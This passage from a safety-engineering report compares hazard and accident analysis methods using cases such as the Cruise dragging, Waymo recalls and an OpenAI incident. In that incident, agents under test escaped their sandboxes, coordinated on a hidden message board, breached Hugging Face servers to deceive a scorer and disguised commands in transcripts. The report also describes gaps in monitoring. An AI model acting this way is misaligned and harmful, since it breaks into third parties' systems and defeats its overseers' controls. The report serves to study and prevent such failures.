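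Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report. The software didn't detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her, although one of the Cruise car's cameras could partly see her legs during the dragging. It argues that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her, and that waiting for a remote worker's confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. A safety driver in the car could have prevented it too, but Cruise had prioritized running cars without one.

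Cruise's response made matters worse. A contractor's remote assistance staff apparently knew about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise staff then played a video of the crash in meetings with regulators. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the dragging, and the staff didn't mention it aloud. Cruise says California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

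Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

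Cruise addressed the dragging of the pedestrian by recalling 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Dismissing executives doesn't by itself ensure that information from a contractor's remote staff reaches the people who talk to regulators.

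### An outage that was also a warning

OpenAI has given the clearest first-hand account of AI agents halting a service. The agents were being trained and tested, not used by customers. They halted one of OpenAI's own services, which supplied software packages to agents working in sandboxes (isolated computers meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems).

According to OpenAI's technical report, in May 2026 an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents were also using the service to reach the internet, which their sandboxes were supposed to prevent. An internal team noticed both problems around then.

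On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By then the agents had gained administrator access to the service. Late on 4 July their heavy traffic made the service unavailable.

OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' passwords, closed the known security hole and told the service's maker about it. Replacing the service also cleared the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another board using a different method.

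These were sensible repairs to the security fault, and preserving the storage protected the evidence. But agents with impossible tasks still had a reason to look for a way out, and the new service still connected sandboxes that were meant to be separate. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although its staff had seen the board twice. Investigators using CAST to analyze the outage would have asked why the agents were in the service at all, and why reports of the two sightings had not reached the people deciding whether to restart.

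### The breach of Hugging Face

The tests that resumed on 7 July belonged to ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

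*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the exercises. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer.

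The agents used unreported security flaws and passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 10 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained a code.

OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the attack had more to do with understanding the scorer than with stealing answers. Hiding the answers better would help against an agent looking for them, but would do little about one that already has the answer and fears disqualification. In either case, an agent would have less reason to cheat if it could report an exercise as impossible and stop without losing credit.

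Several barriers failed or were missing:

- The sandboxes and the limits on internet access both depended on the package service, so flaws in that service weakened both.
- OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests.
- The instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses with customers weren't in place either. In a later test, the customer version of the set-up made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent.
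- The agents' own judgement gave little protection. Some refused to join, but over 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack took part. One agent that had written that it should not harm real systems went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI removed some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only observes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened.

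Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI began investigating its agents only after an alert about its own systems on 19 July. It connected the agents to the breach on 20 July, partly because both companies had found the same stolen passwords.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may restart it, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Of these changes, the pause rule might have made the most difference on 27 June, when responders understood part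 of what was happening and let the test continue.

The outside investigation can't confirm most of this account of the organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the days around the attack. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and had access to over a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs were outside their agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. What is known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

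### Findings on automated cars in 2026

Several official inquiries have examined Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining why Waymo's cars pass school buses that have stopped for children, which is illegal in Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

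Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers did no better. But the case weakens the idea that a remote human is a dependable barrier, because the car had acted correctly until the remote worker's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. Waiting for a remote worker might have saved the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but only if the worker had judged the scene correctly. The preliminary report gives no reason for the wrong answer, so investigators still have to find out what the worker could see.

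Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update how their software handles school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. The school district in Austin has recorded 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta have recorded six. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

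Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the timeline. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026, recalled 3,800 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports Waymo's statement that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, which would mean the state acted on near misses.

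In another case, a barrier worked at least in part. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the car detected the child and braked hard, which greatly reduced its speed, and that investigators found no evidence of speeding. A car within the speed limit may still be going too fast for a street full of children. The investigators are still examining how well such cars anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

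The NTSB has completed its investigations of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. In both crashes a Ford hit stationary vehicles, and according to the data, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. NTSB (2026) found that the drivers relied too much on the automation. The driver-monitoring system missed glances away from the road and couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

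Uber's managers seldom checked whether drivers were paying attention. Ford automated that check with a camera, but the camera can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, so distraction can still go unnoticed. The NTSB also found that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during a crash. As a result, manufacturers often lack the information they need to report crashes, and investigators can't count on having it either.

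### How the cases were selected

Investigators mostly study failures, so these cases can't show how often barriers hold. Most also come from American companies in industries that regulators or reporters already watch.

Counts of ordinary crashes provide a wider sample but are hard to interpret. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. The number of cars also grew, so the rise doesn't show that they became more dangerous. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186. Companies cite lower injury rates than those of human drivers, but experts say a fair comparison is difficult because the cars have so far driven in limited conditions.

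### What recurs

In four of the histories above, a repair came first and the same kind of failure followed.

| Problem | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS pushed the nose down on a false reading | Instructions to pilots | A second crash, about four months later |
| Agents used a shared service to communicate and reach the internet | OpenAI closed the known hole and replaced the service | Agents built a new message board by the day after the restart |
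| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | A software update | Most of the recorded incidents came after the update |
| Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones | A pause and a recall | Cars entered another zone about four months after returning |

Each repair addressed the latest event but left at least some of its causes in place. Boeing still had a system that relied on one sensor, and OpenAI still had a shared service and impossible exercises. Waymo's remaining cause isn't known yet and could differ between the two cases. For instance, even a perfect software update wouldn't prevent a failure caused by a remote worker's wrong answer.

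Selection bias may exaggerate this pattern, because repairs that work are not investigated again. But the cases still support a rule that someone outside the repair team should try to reproduce the failure in a different way before the system goes back into service.

It was also common for someone to know something important before the people who needed the information, as a Boeing test pilot, Cruise's remote staff and an OpenAI team did. The information arrived hours late at Cruise and did not reach the right people at OpenAI for weeks. A reviewer can check for such delays before an accident by picking a minor anomaly from the records and tracing who heard about it, when, and whether any of them had the authority to stop the system.

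### What changes when the failing part is a model or an agent

Engineers could read the rule that made MCAS dangerous and replace it. A learned model may contain no such rule, so the main evidence that a repair works is how the model behaves afterwards, and that evidence takes time to collect.

Unlike a switch, an agent under pressure to finish a task may search for a gap in the barrier, and if it finds one, other agents can use it too. Conventional fault trees handle this badly. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 1,000 agents and over 99.99% with 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and copies of one model tend to try the same things, which would lower the chance of success. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found a way through told the others.

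The access an agent gains can also remain usable after the agent stops. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. To restore the barrier after stopping a run, engineers therefore have to search the surrounding systems for anything the agents left there and assume that every password the agents could reach is compromised.

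Wijk and colleagues could read agents' reasoning at length, which crash investigators cannot do with a pilot who has died. But at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised in the record, apparently to test on a small scale whether they could deceive the scorer. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, though they couldn't rule out having missed some. They had no access to the model that drove most of the attack, so they couldn't replay its decisions.

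The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

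## How reliable the methods are and how to choose among them

OpenAI and the outside investigators examined the same attack on Hugging Face and disagreed about why the agents did it. Anyone who relies on such an analysis needs to know how much the result depends on the analyst. A method is reliable if competent analysts who apply it to the same system reach the same result, and valid if that result is right. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since analysts who all trust the same stuck gauge will reach the same wrong result.

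### Two hospital teams

Shebl and colleagues recruited their two FMEA teams from hospitals in the same English health trust and had them analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five similar steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have spent money on different repairs.

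The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a later catch:

Total ≈ first catch × second catch / marked fish in the second catch

For the hospital teams, this gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. The two lists together contain 83, so about 64 would be on neither. The formula assumes all failures are equally easy to think of, but some are obvious to everyone. This increases the overlap, so the true total is probably higher than 147.

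The teams did understand the process. A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists on the wards recorded the same main steps. But a consultant who reviewed the results noticed that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies.

The teams also expected most of the failures that matched reported incidents to happen at least monthly, while the staff who had reported those incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams could still be right, because many incidents go unreported. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) write in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* that the few studies of FMEA's reliability and validity in healthcare, some of which are their own, have had unfavourable results.

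### Agreement among accident analysts

HFACS should reduce such differences because analysts choose from fixed categories, but they can still disagree about which category fits. For example, Stanton classified the Tempe driver's phone use as a routine violation, while another analyst might have recorded a lapse of attention.

Percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two analysts go through 20 HFACS categories and each decides that 5 apply to an accident, 3 of them the same. They agree on those 3 and on the 13 that neither chose, which is 80% of the categories. But two people who each picked 5 categories at random would agree on 62.5% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

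Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these illustrative figures, the result is (0.8 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A reviewer who reads that HFACS analysts "agreed 80% of the time" should ask for the figure corrected for chance.

The largest test of the systems methods used the Tempe crash. Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, trained 30 safety practitioners and researchers in AcciMap, CAST and a newer network method called AcciNet. The participants practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, then spent an hour analysing the Tempe crash with each method, alone and under exam conditions. They repeated the exercise four weeks later.

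The correlations between analyses were weak to moderate for all three methods. In a subsample of ten participants, different people agreed significantly more when they used CAST. When the researchers compared each person's two attempts, they found no meaningful difference between the methods.

The researchers gave participants a list of causes, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST, and asked them to sort the causes and, for AcciMap, to draw the links between them. Real investigators also have to find the causes and decide what counts as one, so they may agree even less. The shorter list and the finished control structure supplied for the CAST task may explain part of its advantage. But the participants had only brief training, and experienced analysts might do better.

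Other comparisons favour the more structured method. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Jun, Waterson and Filho, 2018) compares four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. With so few analyses, the exact percentages mean little, but the choice of method clearly affected which causes the analysts reported. Hulme and colleagues also describe a study in which three teams used AcciMap on the same healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. The teams agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about the organisation above them, even though covering those higher levels is one of AcciMap's main attractions.

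Validity is harder to test because nobody has a complete list of the true causes or hazards, so researchers usually compare trainees' work with an expert analysis. In an earlier study by Hulme's group, the correlation with the experts was weak to moderate for AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, below the 0.8 the group considers acceptable. In a similar test of STPA and two other risk assessment methods, participants using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were again weak to moderate for all three methods.

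Pooling several people's analyses can make the results more valid. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with that method but that their combined analyses were much more valid. Specialists also reviewed the "false alarms", risks that participants listed and the experts hadn't, and found some of them credible. Hulme and colleagues warn that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings. That is a serious problem in an investigation, where a false cause can lead to a useless or dangerous repair. In a hazard analysis, a false alarm usually takes up an hour of discussion, while a missed hazard can kill someone. The depot should therefore have two small teams list hazards separately before they meet.

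### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in northern England. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. An inspection five days earlier should have revealed the damage, but the track manager who had volunteered to do it forgot to check the points, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

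In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) analysed the official report on the accident using AcciMap, CAST and a version of the Swiss cheese model developed by Australia's transport investigators. All three analyses identified problems in how Network Rail, the company in charge of the track, managed maintenance. Only CAST required the researchers to record what feedback managers lacked. It also took about twice as long, and its results filled several documents, while the results of each other method fitted on one diagram.

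The official report limited what the analysts could find. It had no information for AcciMap's top level, national government, and too little to show whether Network Rail's reorganisations since 2002 had increased the risk, a question that is part of a CAST analysis. Investigators should therefore choose a method while they can still interview witnesses and request records.

The study is more informative about effort and presentation than about reliability, because only one researcher carried out each analysis. Underwood and Waterson judged AcciMap's reliability low and the reliability of the other two methods moderate, but Stanton and colleagues placed AcciMap among the best methods on a set of criteria that included reliability. The measured results are better evidence when expert opinions differ this much, and they give CAST a modest advantage.

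### Does STPA reveal hazards that older methods miss?

A second review with any method is likely to find something new. A hospital that had finished one FMEA and then asked the other team for another would have added 33 failures to its list without changing method. Supporters of STPA often point to hazards that it revealed after other reviews had finished, such as the flaws in Google's approved design, but some of these findings may be due to the second look rather than the method.

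A fair test would therefore give several teams the same information and number of hours, assign each team either STPA or an older method, and have judges rate the findings without knowing which method produced them. Neither Google nor Mylius ran such a test.

The number of findings is also a poor measure, because one analyst may list a single hazard as five entries. A better measure is whether the extra findings led engineers to change the design or correctly predicted an accident. Google's fixes and early warnings are therefore better evidence for STPA than any count of hazards.

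At the depot, the FMEA did not include fuel running downhill from a higher tank, but the fault tree had a branch for it. A careful analyst can therefore find this hazard with an older method, though STPA makes it harder to overlook. It is plausible that STPA reveals more than FMEA, but the case that it reveals more than a well-built fault tree is weaker.

### When to set the older methods aside

Carlucci and colleagues decided against the older methods for their study of the AI laboratory. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams trace harm to failed components and need a clear triggering event. HAZOP assumes a process with a known design intent and no adversary, and FMEA examines parts one at a time. Numerical models of losing control of an AI system need an agreed list of steps to assign probabilities to and past catastrophes to calibrate against, and neither exists.

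In one of their own findings, the laboratory's agent writes code and tests that enter the company's codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Over months, the tests increasingly reflect the agent's habits, including its mistakes, and become less able to catch those mistakes. An analyst could draw a fault tree for a particular accident that results, but no single event starts the decline in the tests.

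They support their case with argument and didn't try the older methods on the laboratory to compare the results. They also overstate how far fault trees depend on broken parts, since the "No Miracles" rule covers components that work normally. The newer methods needed some adjustment too. FRAM assumes technology behaves consistently, which isn't true of an AI agent, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override that assumption. They also discarded two of the patterns they developed with FRAM, one because the laboratory's safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was just ordinary software quality control.

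The older methods are still better where the parts and the demands on them are well defined. The depot's high-level switch has one function and a test record, and the depot can count how often the switch is needed. A fault tree can therefore show how much risk the managers would add by testing it every six months instead of every three. STPA doesn't use failure rates, so it can't estimate that added risk. Carlucci and colleagues accept numerical models for cyberattacks, where there is a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of intelligence on attackers support the estimates.

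An AI laboratory can use both approaches on the same safeguard. It can use a fault tree to estimate how often a shutdown command would fail to reach the agent's servers, and STPA to examine whether anyone would give the command in time.

### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of it. In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) used ChatGPT 3.5 to re-examine British Airways flight 5390, whose cockpit windscreen blew out in 1990 because maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. They gave the model nine steps of CAST as prompts and then asked it for an AcciMap.

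The model made several mistakes:

- It gave a part number that didn't match the official report.
- Its first control structure covered little beyond the maintenance technicians and their procedures.
- After further prompting it added the airline's quality control and the regulator but left out air traffic control.
- On the third attempt it included air traffic control but put it under the authority of the flight crew.
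- Its AcciMap diagrams stayed superficial even after feedback, though the researchers found the accompanying text credible.

The only one of the nine CAST steps that the researchers accepted without changes was a list of 13 safety constraints. Even that list is doubtful, because it includes "Periodic refresher training" and "Design with safety redundancies", which are general measures rather than conditions the aircraft must always meet. A proper constraint would be that the windscreen must stay in place under cabin pressure.

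The accident was also an easy test, because its causes were already settled and widely published. The model may have repeated what others had concluded, so the study can't show how well it would analyze a new accident. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but testing them on a famous accident would have the same weakness.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that splits the work between an ordinary program and a language model. The program creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model fills the entries in. This prevents the model from silently skipping a type of unsafe action, but it can't make up for a controller or command that the model left out of the control structure.

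Researchers tested models from five companies on a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions the models listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals, so the choice of model mattered far more than chance. The study doesn't show how many of the extra entries were useful.

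One model broke off its answer in eight entries, and the tool recorded these as "not applicable". The log shows what happened, but someone who read only the finished analysis could think that the model had considered and dismissed those dangers.

Tetteh and colleagues then used the tool to analyze itself as a system that could cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, and derived 29 principles to control it. They tested the principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 when the tool's instructions included the 21 principles about how to write an analysis. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest barely changed the score.

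The researchers reported that one of their earlier results did not hold when they repeated the test. An exploratory run had suggested that the tool covered all eight themes about its own governance, such as keeping logs, only when it had the fullest set of principles. In the repeat, which used fixed settings, it covered six themes with no principles and three with the full set.

The measure of coverage was also rough. It relied on a keyword search, which agreed with a language model's judgments of the same analyses with a kappa of only 0.39. No safety engineers have independently scored the results, so nobody knows how the tool compares with a human team.

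The same study shows how hard it is to measure agreement. The tool's original check reported total disagreement between models whenever they used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words was better, but for most kinds of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than comparing by meaning. Human studies have the same problem, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded failures are the same.

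For the depot, a language model is most useful after the human teams have finished their own lists, because it can then suggest additions without influencing their thinking. Someone who knows the site should check every suggestion and every "not applicable". People should still do the scoring, because the models' scores differed so much from the experts' in the radiotherapy study.

### A table for choosing

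When choosing a method, analysts should start from the question they need to answer. The effort ratings in the table below are rough judgements, except where an entry mentions a particular project.

| Question | Stage | Data needed | Effort | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can each part or step fail? | Design, and after each update | Functions of each part; incident records | Medium | FMEA, with HAZOP guide words | Combined failures; harm when every part works |
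| Which combinations cause one particular event? | Design, and before changing a barrier | System layout; failure rates if numbers are needed | Medium, or high with numbers | Fault tree | Other unwanted events; gradual decline |
| What follows the event, and are the barriers enough? | Before operation | Test records and response times for barriers | Medium | Event tree, bow-tie or LOPA | Causes nobody listed; barriers that share a weakness |
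| How could control be unsafe with nothing broken? | Early design, and after each change | Who controls what, and with what feedback | High at first; 26 hours in one Google project | STPA | Likelihood; controllers left off the map |
| Does every safety task have an owner? | Planning | Documents that describe the intended operation | Medium | STECA | What people do in practice |
| How could ordinary variation add up to harm? | Operation | Observation of real work | High | FRAM | Deliberate evasion of safeguards |
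| What if the system does the worst thing it can? | Before granting permissions | Worst events; every route to them | High | CCE | Lesser harms; harm with no single place to block it |
| Which levels of society contributed? | Investigation | Evidence from the equipment up to government | Medium | AcciMap | Why decisions made sense at the time |
| Why did each controller act as it did? | Investigation | Interviews; the control structure | High; about twice as long as AcciMap at Grayrigg | CAST | Influences outside the control structure |
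| What recurs across many accidents? | After several investigations | Reports sorted into the same categories | Low for each accident | HFACS | Regulators; the reasons for software errors |
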